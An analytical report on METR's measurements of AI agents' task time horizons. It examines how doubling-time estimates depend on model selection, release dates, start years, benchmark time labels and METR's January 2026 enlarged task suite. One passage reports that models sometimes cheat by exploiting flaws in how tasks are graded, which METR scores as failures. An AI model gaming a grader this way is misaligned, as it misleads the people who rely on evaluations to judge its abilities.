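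The slope also depends on which date counts as a model's release. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer first publicly announced the model. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version until November 5. Plotting GPT-2 at the later date would shorten the doubling time from 207 to 192 days.

For o3, METR's data depart from the definition by using the release date, April 16, 2025, instead of the date OpenAI announced the model, December 20, 2024. The December date would make the line slightly steeper and shorten the doubling time by about one day. The slope is much more sensitive to GPT-2's date because it is so far from the average date.

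METR also put more work into some models than others. Its engineers spent two to three weeks each on improving the performance of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. They also ran o1 and o1-preview in different agent programs from most models, because both had trouble using tools and responding to feedback. These differences could raise the recent end of the trend line. But leaving out any one of these three models changes the doubling time by a day at most, so a moderate advantage for them would not affect the long-run slope much.

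### Which models count as frontier

Kwa and colleagues measured 16 models and fitted the line to the 12 they considered frontier models. Each of the 12 had a longer horizon than every other model METR had measured that was released on or before the same date. The four that did not are the January 2024 version of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and o4-mini, which came out on the same day as o3 and had a shorter horizon.

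A rule like this is necessary because the trend is supposed to describe the best AI available at each date. For example, METR's data include Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in June 2024, which had a horizon of 2.2 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the same month, had a horizon of 18 minutes. If the fit included models like Qwen2-72B, its slope would depend on how many weaker models METR happened to test each year.

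Including the four near-frontier models barely changes the doubling time in the long-run fit, from 207 to 208 days, but shortens it from 185 to 160 days in the fit from 2023 onward. Three of the four date from early 2024 and have horizons of 5 to 7 minutes, shorter than that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4. They lower the early part of the fitted line, which makes the line steeper.

Selecting record-breaking models may also introduce a slight bias. Measured horizons contain errors, and a model is more likely to set a record when its horizon is overestimated. This effect grows with the number of models tested. METR had at most one model a year to choose from before 2023 and many more in 2024, so the bias is probably larger for recent models and makes the line a little too steep.

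The set of candidates is also incomplete. Nine of the 12 models are from OpenAI, three are from Anthropic, and none are from Google. METR warns that it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases, so its measurements may leave out some of the most capable models. A missing record-holder from 2024 would have little effect on the line because other points are close to it, but a better model from 2019 or 2020 would have far more effect because it would replace a point with high leverage.

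### What METR found by resampling the models

Resampling the models tests more systematically how much the result depends on them. With 12 models, 35% of the random samples omit GPT-2, and 11% omit both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

METR concluded that the predicted date of a one-month horizon was not especially sensitive to the choice of models, and the refits above support this. Fitting all 12 models gives July 2029, close to METR's central estimate of mid-2029. The date moves to April 2029 without GPT-2, to October 2029 without o3, and to January 2029 without the models from before 2023. These shifts are small compared with METR's 80% interval, which is roughly two years wide.

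The fit without the four oldest models puts the date in January 2028, a year and a half earlier than the full fit, but fewer than 1% of random samples leave out all four. Resampling treats the models as interchangeable points scattered around a single line, so it can show that no one release determines the seven-month figure. It is a poor test of whether the line bends, because most samples contain at least one of the oldest models and average over the same six years.

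## Early 2025: first signs of a four-month doubling

METR wrote in the abstract of the paper's first version, in March 2025, that "the trend may have accelerated in 2024". Its evidence was that the two latest models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons above the long-run trend, though METR considered the gap difficult to distinguish from noise. The gap remained when METR gave partial credit for graded tasks, but this is a weak check because partial credit favors recent models.

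The current version, which includes o3, has slightly stronger evidence of acceleration. Kwa and colleagues still write only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024", but they also found o3 further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reports a doubling time of about four months for software tasks since 2024.

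In the first version, METR extrapolated the long-run trend to a central estimate of late 2029 for a one-month horizon. If progress instead followed the 2024–2025 trend, METR gave a 50% chance that AI agents would reach that horizon in 2027 or early 2028.

### From 104 days to 143

The first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper gave a doubling time of 104 days (3.4 months) for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The current version gives 143 days (4.7 months). Horizons grow about elevenfold a year at the first rate and about sixfold at the second, compared with 3.4-fold at the long-run rate.

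METR was much less confident in the recent trend than in the long-run one because it was based on so few models. The first version used six frontier models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and adding o3 brought the total to seven.

It is odd that the estimate got longer, since adding o3 should make the line steeper. Refitting the line to the horizons listed in the previous section gives 120 days for the six earlier models and 109 days with o3. (This and the other refits below are new calculations, not METR's.)

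The increase from 104 to 143 days therefore has some other cause, probably a different choice of models. All the frontier and near-frontier models from 2024 alone give a doubling time of 105 days, close to the original 104. The seven frontier models plus the November 2023 version of GPT-4 give 142 days, close to the later 143. These results show that one additional model can account for most of the difference, but they don't prove which models METR used.

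### The models at either end

GPT-4o and o3 largely determine the slope of the seven-model fit because, as the earliest and latest releases, they have the most leverage. They account for 62% of the sum of squared distances from the average release date. o1-preview, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all released near the middle of the period, together account for only 4%.

Leaving out any one of the seven models gives a doubling time between 100 and 120 days. Leaving out both GPT-4o and o3 gives 146 days.

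Claude 3 Opus, a near-frontier model released two months before GPT-4o, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes. Adding it to the seven models would shorten the doubling time only from 109 to 107 days, because the line through those seven, extended back to March 2024, already predicts a horizon of 6.9 minutes for it.

The seven points lie close to their line. The regression gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 87 to 145 days for the doubling time, which excludes the long-run figure of 207 days. But this interval assumes that the models' errors are independent and, more problematically, that the start date was chosen without looking at the data.

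### How the start date changes the answer

The following table shows the doubling time for frontier models up to o3, depending on where the fit begins:

| First model in the fit | Released | Models | Doubling time | Without o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 12 | 207 days | 213 days |
| GPT-4 (March) | Mar 2023 | 9 | 185 days | 212 days |
| GPT-4 (November) | Nov 2023 | 8 | 142 days | 164 days |
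| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 | 109 days | 120 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | Jun 2024 | 6 | 118 days | 146 days |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 5 | 100 days | 123 days |

Moving the start from March 2023 to May 2024 drops only two models, both versions of GPT-4, but shortens the doubling time from 185 to 109 days. Moving it even later has a smaller and less consistent effect.

The two GPT-4 versions matter so much because horizons grew very slowly after them. The longest measured horizon rose from 5.4 minutes in March 2023 to 9.2 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024, or one doubling every 18 months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 38 days after GPT-4o, had twice its horizon. The long-run line predicts a horizon of 17 minutes at GPT-4o's release, and GPT-4o reached about half of that, so a fit that begins with GPT-4o begins at a low point.

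GPT-4o's low position is probably not just a measurement error, since the three near-frontier models from early 2024 had even shorter horizons.

This history could mean that the pace increased in 2024 and stayed higher, or that progress stalled after GPT-4 and then caught up with the old trend. Catching up is enough to explain the data through Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Horizons grew about tenfold in the 713 days between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or one doubling every 211 days, which is almost exactly the long-run rate. Between the first GPT-4 and o3, the average doubling time was 176 days, so o3 is the first model whose horizon is clearly longer than catching up would explain.

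Under either interpretation, the fast rate did not apply in 2023. Extending the seven-model line back to March 2023 gives a predicted horizon of 43 seconds for GPT-4, about an eighth of what METR measured.

### The replication on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified appeared to show even faster growth, with a doubling time of about 70 days. Kwa and colleagues took the results for six models from the benchmark's official repository: the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1.

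The paper compares the 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified with 143 days on METR's own tasks, but the two figures cover different models. For the same six models, the doubling time on METR's tasks is 155 days, still more than twice as long. This suggests that the difference comes from the tasks or their time labels.

The labels put each problem in one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. METR used the geometric mean of each band's limits as its time, which gives 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. It assumed an upper limit of 16 hours for the top band, but only three problems are in that band. METR treated problems from the same project as one task family.

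Because the labels assume an engineer who already knows the code, they understate the contractors' times far more on easy problems than on hard ones:

| Band | Time METR assigned | Contractors' average time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (four problems) | 3.9 minutes | 33 minutes | 8.4 |
| 1 to 4 hours (two problems) | 120 minutes | 132 minutes | 1.1 |

From the lower band of easy problems to the upper band of hard ones, the assigned time grows 31-fold, or about five doublings, while the contractors' time grows only fourfold, or two doublings. If the same proportion holds along the whole scale, a model time horizon that doubles every 70 days on the assigned times would double about every 170 days on the contractors' times.

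The last column below converts the SWE-bench horizons in this way:

| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench, as labeled | SWE-bench, contractor scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 20 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 18 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 min | 5.9 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min | 59 min |
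| o1 | 39 min | 51 min | 93 min |

After the conversion, o1's horizon is about five times that of Claude 3 Opus, close to the sixfold ratio on METR's tasks. The converted horizons are two to four times longer than those on METR's tasks, but they grow at about the same rate.

The conversion is crude because it relies on seven attempts at six problems, none from the 15-minute-to-one-hour band, but it shows that the label bias is large enough to explain the whole difference. In its announcement, METR more cautiously attributed the faster rate "at least partially" to the labels. The 70-day figure is therefore poor evidence for a doubling time shorter than four months, and only weak evidence that the pace increased at all.

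METR's July 2025 comparison across domains provides somewhat better support. It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and two sets of software tasks, doubling every two to six months, so fast recent growth was not unique to METR's own suite. But the range is wide, and a six-month doubling would be close to the old trend.

### How surprising o3 was

In the current version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006. If o3 belonged to the same exponential trend as the earlier models and differed from it only by chance, a gap at least this large would occur about 0.6% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 99.4% chance that the trend accelerated.

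The result depends on what counts as chance variation. An ordinary regression test on the published horizons is less conclusive:

1. A line through the 11 earlier models predicts 47 minutes for o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. The gap is a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings.
2. The earlier models typically differ from their line by a factor of 1.4. Together with the uncertainty in the line itself, this gives the prediction a standard error of 0.55 doublings.
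3. o3 is therefore 2.2 standard errors above the prediction, which with so few models corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06.

If o3's horizon is 1.6 hours, the shorter figure listed in *AI Doubling Rate*, the p-value is about 0.10. METR's much smaller value presumably comes from a different estimate of the chance variation. For example, a test that includes only errors from the choice of tasks would leave out ordinary differences between models, such as GPT-3.5 having half the horizon the trend predicts for its release date.

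The p-value for o3 would also be weaker evidence if METR had chosen to test o3 because it stood out. Among 12 models on a common trend, there is about a 7% chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.006 or lower. This objection is limited, because o3 was the newest model and the obvious one to test.

Even if o3's position is not due to chance, a single point cannot show what has changed. The slope may have become steeper, so that later models pull further and further away from the old line. There may have been a one-time jump, after which growth continues at the old rate from a higher level. Or o3 may simply be unusually good at this kind of task, and later models will return to the old line. All three are compatible with a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, but they lead to different predictions:

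| Explanation | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 is an exception | 1.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| One-time jump, then the old slope | 3.3 hours | 6 hours |
| New slope with a four-month doubling | 5.2 hours | 15 hours |

After six months, the predictions for a one-time jump and a lasting change in the growth rate differ by a factor of only 1.6, which is within the measurement error for a single model. After a year, they differ by a factor of 2.4. It therefore takes several more model releases to tell the two apart.

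In the first version of its paper, METR suggested that developers had recently begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, and that this might be a one-time boost from easy improvements. On balance, though, METR expected such training to make horizons grow faster than they had between 2019 and 2024.

Kwa and colleagues left it to future work to formally test whether the slope had changed. They recommended change-point analysis, which fits a line that can bend at an unknown date and checks whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. The test has to account for the search over possible dates, because picking the best of many will make even a steady trend look as if it had changed. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a later analysis by the research group Epoch AI, dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, five months after the release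 of GPT-4o.

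## April to December 2025: new models as a test of the two rates

The first version of METR's paper gave two candidate doubling times, seven months over the long run and roughly four months since 2024. Models released afterwards are a fairer test of these figures than the models in the paper, because nobody could have chosen the figures to fit them.

A simple form of the test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latest model in that version, which had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. The last two columns below show what later models would have reached if horizons had doubled every seven months (213 days) or every four months (122 days) from then on. These predictions, and any doubling times in this section without a named source, are new calculations.

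| Model | Developer | Released in 2025 | 50% time horizon | Seven-month prediction | Four-month prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16 | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 6 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 9 | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 27 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 35 min | 2 h 22 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 19 | 2 h 42 min | 2 h 14 min | 4 h 17 min |
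| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 24 | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 16 min | 4 h 24 min |

The horizons are the ones METR first reported, on its original tasks. Its larger suite of January 2026 gave somewhat different values. For o3, the current version of the paper gives 110 minutes, but METR's published list, which includes the later models, gives a figure close to the original 92 minutes, so 92 is better for comparing o3 with those models.

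All five models are above the seven-month prediction. GPT-5 is almost exactly on the four-month prediction, o3 and Opus 4.5 are above it, and Grok 4 is a little below it. Only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is clearly closer to the seven-month prediction. In its report on that model, METR also placed it between the two trends and within the 95% confidence interval of both.

The measurement errors are large compared with the gaps in the table. According to METR's January note, the intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, which for GPT-5 would mean roughly 1.1 to 4.6 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and Opus 4.5's from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. All five intervals contain both predictions.

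### Starting from o3 instead

The five results also share a starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are not independent tests. If METR underestimated that model's time horizon, growth since then looks too fast for all five. When the starting point is o3 instead, GPT-5's result supports the slower rate. The seven-month rate then predicts 2 hours 13 minutes for GPT-5 and the four-month rate predicts 2 hours 55 minutes, while its measured time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

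o3's high score could mean that o3 was an exception, that there was a one-time jump, or that the slope had changed. The later models count against the first explanation. The long-run line fitted without o3 predicts 1 hour 8 minutes for GPT-5, half of what METR measured, and 1 hour 37 minutes for Opus 4.5, a third of the measured value. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had time horizons at least 1.7 times as long as the line predicts.

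The other two explanations, a one-time jump and a new slope, were harder to separate. Until late November the one-time jump looked better. GPT-5 came within four minutes of what a jump followed by seven-month doubling predicts, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of even that prediction (2 hours 42 minutes against 3 hours 6 minutes). But Opus 4.5's measured horizon was about 50% above the 3 hours 9 minutes predicted by the jump and 11% below the 5 hours 25 minutes predicted by the new slope.

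### Doubling times from pairs of models

Many readers of METR's data estimate the current pace from two recent releases. The formula is

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

Between o3 and GPT-5, 113 days passed and the horizon grew from 92 to 137 minutes. The ratio is 1.49, or 0.57 doublings, so the doubling time is 113 / 0.57, or about 197 days. The table repeats this for other pairs:

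| Pair | Days | Growth | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 1.49 times | 0.57 | 197 days (6.5 months) |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 | 1.18 times | 0.24 | 430 days (14 months) |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 109 | 2.11 times | 1.08 | 101 days (3.3 months) |
| o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 217 | 1.76 times | 0.82 | 266 days (8.7 months) |
| o3 to Opus 4.5 | 222 | 3.14 times | 1.65 | 134 days (4.4 months) |

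Measured from o3 to a model released on November 19, horizons doubled every 8.7 months, slower than the long-run trend. Measured from o3 to a model released five days later, they doubled every 4.4 months. The estimate changed because the two models, which come from different companies, differ by about as much as the progress of the previous seven months, not because AI development doubled its speed in five days.

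Short windows give such unstable results because the error in the measured horizons stays about the same size while the number of doublings shrinks. Suppose the measured ratio between two models' horizons could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is 0.58 doublings. GPT-5's horizon is only 0.57 doublings longer than o3's, so the true doubling time could be anything from 98 days to infinity (no growth). From o3 to Opus 4.5, it could be between 99 and 208 days, a range that includes four months and almost reaches seven. Over the 12.8 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the same error leaves the average doubling time between 185 and 202 days.

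A factor of 1.5 is a modest assumption. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizon estimates themselves, but that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 18% above GPT-5's, which is in that range.

For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked through failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding these tasks raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same 28%, so the problems had not affected the measured growth between the two models.

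The effects of METR's scoring rules cancel only if METR applies the same rules to both models. Models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, and METR counts clear cases as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. Comparing that figure with GPT-5's normal score would reduce the doubling time between the two models from 430 days to 139.

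Fitting a line to all the record-setting models is much steadier than comparing pairs. The following fits start with GPT-4o in May 2024 and also include Claude Opus 4.1, which held the record at 1.9 hours for two days before GPT-5 came out:

| Last model in the fit | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7 | 115 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 128 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 11 | 136 days |
| Opus 4.5 | 12 | 132 days |

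Starting from GPT-4o, a low point, makes these lines somewhat too steep. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 instead gives a doubling time of 144 days through Opus 4.5. Either way, the recent doubling time stayed between four and five months through the 2025 releases. The fit that ends five days before Opus 4.5 gives nearly the same result.

### Models that fell below the line

Most models that METR tested in this period set no record. The June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a horizon of 39.5 minutes, according to METR's data as reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*. That was less than half of o3's horizon and about the same as o1's six months earlier. It was below even the long-run line without o3, which predicts 55 minutes for that date. The May update of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a horizon of 32 minutes.

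Anthropic's models were closer to the frontier. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.4 hours in May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2 hours in September, but in both cases an OpenAI model had already done better.

None of these are included in a frontier fit, because the fit is meant to describe how fast the best available model improves. The rule also makes models that METR has overestimated more likely to be included. The most likely candidate in 2025 is Opus 4.5, the newest model and the one furthest above its predecessor.

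The measured doubling time also depends on the developer. OpenAI's record rose from 92 minutes with o3 to 162 minutes with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gives the doubling time of 8.7 months (about 265 days) in the table of pairs. Anthropic's rose from 56 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 289 with Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 115 days. Part of the gap comes from the starting points, because the OpenAI figure starts at o3 and so leaves out the jump to that model. Measured from o1 in December 2024, OpenAI's record doubled about every 170 days.

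### How observers read the data before Opus 4.5

In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which estimates that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but added that the data also fit a one-time bump at o3 followed by roughly the old pace.

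Doubling times are similar for the record-holders. Their horizons doubled every 181 days from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o1, released in December 2024, and every 135 days from o1 to GPT-5.

These yearly rates depend on counting o3 as a 2025 model, which Greenblatt did because OpenAI released it in April, though OpenAI had announced it on December 20, 2024. If o3 is instead counted as the last model to set a record in 2024, the doubling time is 120 days for 2024 and 400 days for 2025 up to GPT-5, so the speed-up becomes a slowdown. Using the December date probably credits 2024 with some progress made in 2025, since OpenAI may have improved the model before releasing it. Still, one model near the boundary can reverse the result, so a split by calendar year is weak evidence of a change in pace.

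At the start of the year, Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was plausible, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was almost two doublings short of that. Greenblatt therefore lowered the probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. When a reader asked whether this put too much weight on a single release, Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that the update did not come mostly from GPT-5, which had only prompted the write-up.

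The same data bore on whether growth was faster than exponential. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the pace should have increased after o3, but the 197-day doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 suggested that it had slowed. Greenblatt argued that a plain exponential still fitted well and was the simpler explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo expects doublings to get shorter, and the two disagreed mainly about timing. Greenblatt thought faster-than-exponential growth would eventually make a big difference, but gave only a 10 or 15% chance that it would halve the average doubling time before AI could do month-long tasks at 80% reliability. Kokotajlo put that chance at about 35%.

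METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August suggested that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". In November, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement" and warned that it had been making projections for only about eight months. Its 97.5th-percentile projection for OpenAI's models was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

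### Claude Opus 4.5

METR published its estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon on December 19. If the record had doubled every 170 days, as Greenblatt expected, it would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes by the time Opus 4.5 came out, but METR's estimate was 35% higher. This result made the case for a one-time bump at o3 much weaker. In its January note, METR estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

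The pairs give a doubling time of 6.5 months before GPT-5 and 3.3 months after it. Taken literally, they suggest that the doubling time halved during 2025, an acceleration that GPT-5 had seemed to be evidence against. But both figures depend on GPT-5's measured horizon, so an error in it moves them in opposite directions. If GPT-5's true horizon were 20% longer than measured, the first doubling time would be 135 days and the second 134.

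Opus 4.5's horizon was the least certain of the five. The upper end of its interval was 4.2 times the estimate, and the lower end was below GPT-5's horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both ends were within a factor of 2.2 of the estimate. Thomas Kwa wrote in the January note that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Measured from o3, 3.5 hours would mean a doubling every 186 days and 6.5 hours a doubling every 107 days, so even this much narrower range covers most of the gap between the two rates.

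The upper end mostly reflects a shortage of long tasks. METR said it would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours. A month earlier, it had scored a hypothetical "composite" agent that matches the best real agent on each task, and its horizon was only about 10 hours on the full suite.

The jump also disappears at a higher success rate. METR put the 80% time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, compared with about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 26 for GPT-5. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, when the usual ratio is four to six. Its fitted curve is unusually flat, and better results on long tasks can be enough to flatten a curve. So the similar 80% figures don't prove that Opus 4.5 was no more reliable than GPT-5, but they are a reason not to measure progress by the 50% figure alone.

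*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of how people use these results, objects that large conclusions about AI progress in 2025 rest on only 14 tasks. These take people one to four hours, the range the record passed through that year. The critique uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of what can go wrong. The model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, which would suggest a horizon of more than an hour, but the fitted curve gave it 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

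METR agreed that the number of tasks had become a problem. The original suite had enough tasks to estimate a slope over six years, but too few longer than two hours to measure the newest models well. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November says that most of the tasks took people eight hours or less and that frontier models could already do many of them, so METR was building longer ones.

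## January 2026: a larger task suite and a faster estimate

On January 29, 2026, METR released an enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and used it to remeasure the frontier models since GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so estimated annual growth rose from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Both estimates use the same models, so the whole difference comes from how METR measured them.

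### What METR changed

METR kept the method of the original paper but changed the tasks and the software that runs them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared the data released for the two suites and found 155 tasks in common, which means METR added 73 tasks and dropped 15.

| | Original suite (TH1) | Enlarged suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
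| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks without a measured human time | 21 | 66 |

METR expanded the suite mainly to add long tasks. These are expensive to time, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest. For the others, it relies on experts' estimates or on how long the task took someone during quality testing. Excluding the very short SWAA tasks, the share of tasks without a measured time rose from 20% to 41%.

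Most of the measured times are short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) analyzed the 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with measured times. Three quarters took people less than 1.3 hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours.

METR also replaced Vivaria, its own program for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR reran almost everything. According to Zhao, only 1,707 of the 24,008 runs in the new data also appear in the old data. A model's horizon could therefore change because of the new tasks, the new software or chance differences between runs, and the published horizons do not separate these causes.

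### Old and new horizons

The table compares the two suites for 11 models that set or roughly matched the record at their release. The new values are the ones METR published before it corrected an error in its curve fit in March 2026.

| Model | Released | Original suite | Enlarged suite | New / old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March) | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | 4 min | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (November) | Nov 2023 | 8.6 min | 4 min | 0.5 |
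| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 6 min | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | Jun 2024 | 18 min | 11 min | 0.6 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22 min | 19 min | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 29 min | 20 min | 0.7 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 39 min | 38 min | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 1.1 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 2 h 1 min | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 1.6 |
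| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 1.1 |

Every horizon up to o1 went down, though o1's barely moved, and every later one went up.

The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, but its interval became much narrower. METR reported that the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate (4.2 in its December interval) to 2.3 times, or about 12 hours. With only 14 long tasks, some bootstrap samples contained hardly any that Opus 4.5 failed, so almost nothing limited how high the horizon estimate could go. Such samples are less common with 31 long tasks. The narrower interval still doesn't account for error in the task times, including those of the 26 long tasks that nobody had timed.

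### Why the line became steeper

The larger suite shortened the estimated doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out 640 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the original suite, its horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's, or 4.0 doublings, so the average doubling time was 160 days. On the enlarged suite, it was 54 times as long, or 5.7 doublings, so the average was 111 days. The enlarged suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. The first change alone would have given a doubling time of 126 days, and the second alone would have given 138 days.

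A line fitted to all 11 models gives a doubling time of 165 days with the old horizons, the same as METR's figure, and 134 days with the new ones. METR's figure for the new horizons is 131 days, and the difference is probably due to rounding, since the shortest new horizons are given in whole minutes. This fit and the refits below were calculated for this report. The next table shows the doubling times when only some of the horizons are updated.

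| Models with new horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 165 days |
| Both versions of GPT-4 | 146 days |
| The four oldest (GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 142 days |
| The four newest (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5) | 153 days |
| All 11 | 134 days |

The two versions of GPT-4 account for about half of the increase in slope, or a little more. They strongly affect the slope because they are the earliest models in the fit, and their estimated time horizons are shorter on the new suite. The largest part of the revision is therefore to the trend's starting point in 2023, not to the capabilities of the 2025 models.

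These early horizons are also hard to estimate precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model whose horizon is in that range succeeds about as often on 15-minute tasks as on 4-minute ones. A small change in its results can therefore move the 50% point a long way. On the enlarged suite, every model from GPT-4 to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a horizon between 4 and 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think the gain in ability from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon "may be quite small indeed." The drop in the November GPT-4's horizon from 9 to 4 minutes may also reflect a small difference in performance, yet it accounts for about a third of the change in slope.

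### Doubling times for different start years

Tadepalli gives METR's new estimates with their 95% confidence intervals:

| Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold (3.1 to 4.8) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold (4.8 to 10.6) |

METR did not measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 again, so the first row's trend line from 2019 has to combine their old horizons with the new horizons of later models. Doing this with the 11 models above gives a doubling time of 197 days, almost exactly the published figure.

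Mixing the two suites probably has little effect on the long-run trend, because the horizons of the three oldest models depend almost entirely on SWAA tasks, and the number of SWAA tasks did not change. But GPT-4's horizon fell on the enlarged suite, and nobody knows whether GPT-3.5's would have fallen too. If it had, the long-run line would be slightly steeper.

The new tasks hardly changed the long-run estimate. The doubling time is 199 days with the original horizons for all 14 models, and the new suite shortens it by only two days. The rest of the decline from the paper's 207 days comes from adding GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. In a fit that begins in 2019, the average release date is in November 2023, close to the two versions of GPT-4, so lowering their horizons has little effect on the slope. In a fit that begins in 2023, they are among the earliest models, so lowering their horizons has a larger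 effect.

Starting the fit in 2024 gives an even faster rate. The nine models from GPT-4o onward have a doubling time of 96 days on the enlarged suite and 121 days on the original one. The 132 days given earlier came from a fit that also included Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. As before, GPT-4o is a low starting point, which makes the line steeper.

### How much the estimated task times matter

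If the estimated times for the long tasks are too high, the newest models' estimated horizons are too long and the trend line is too steep. In its March note, METR suspects that the times for most of the longest tasks are overestimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. As a rough check, it capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

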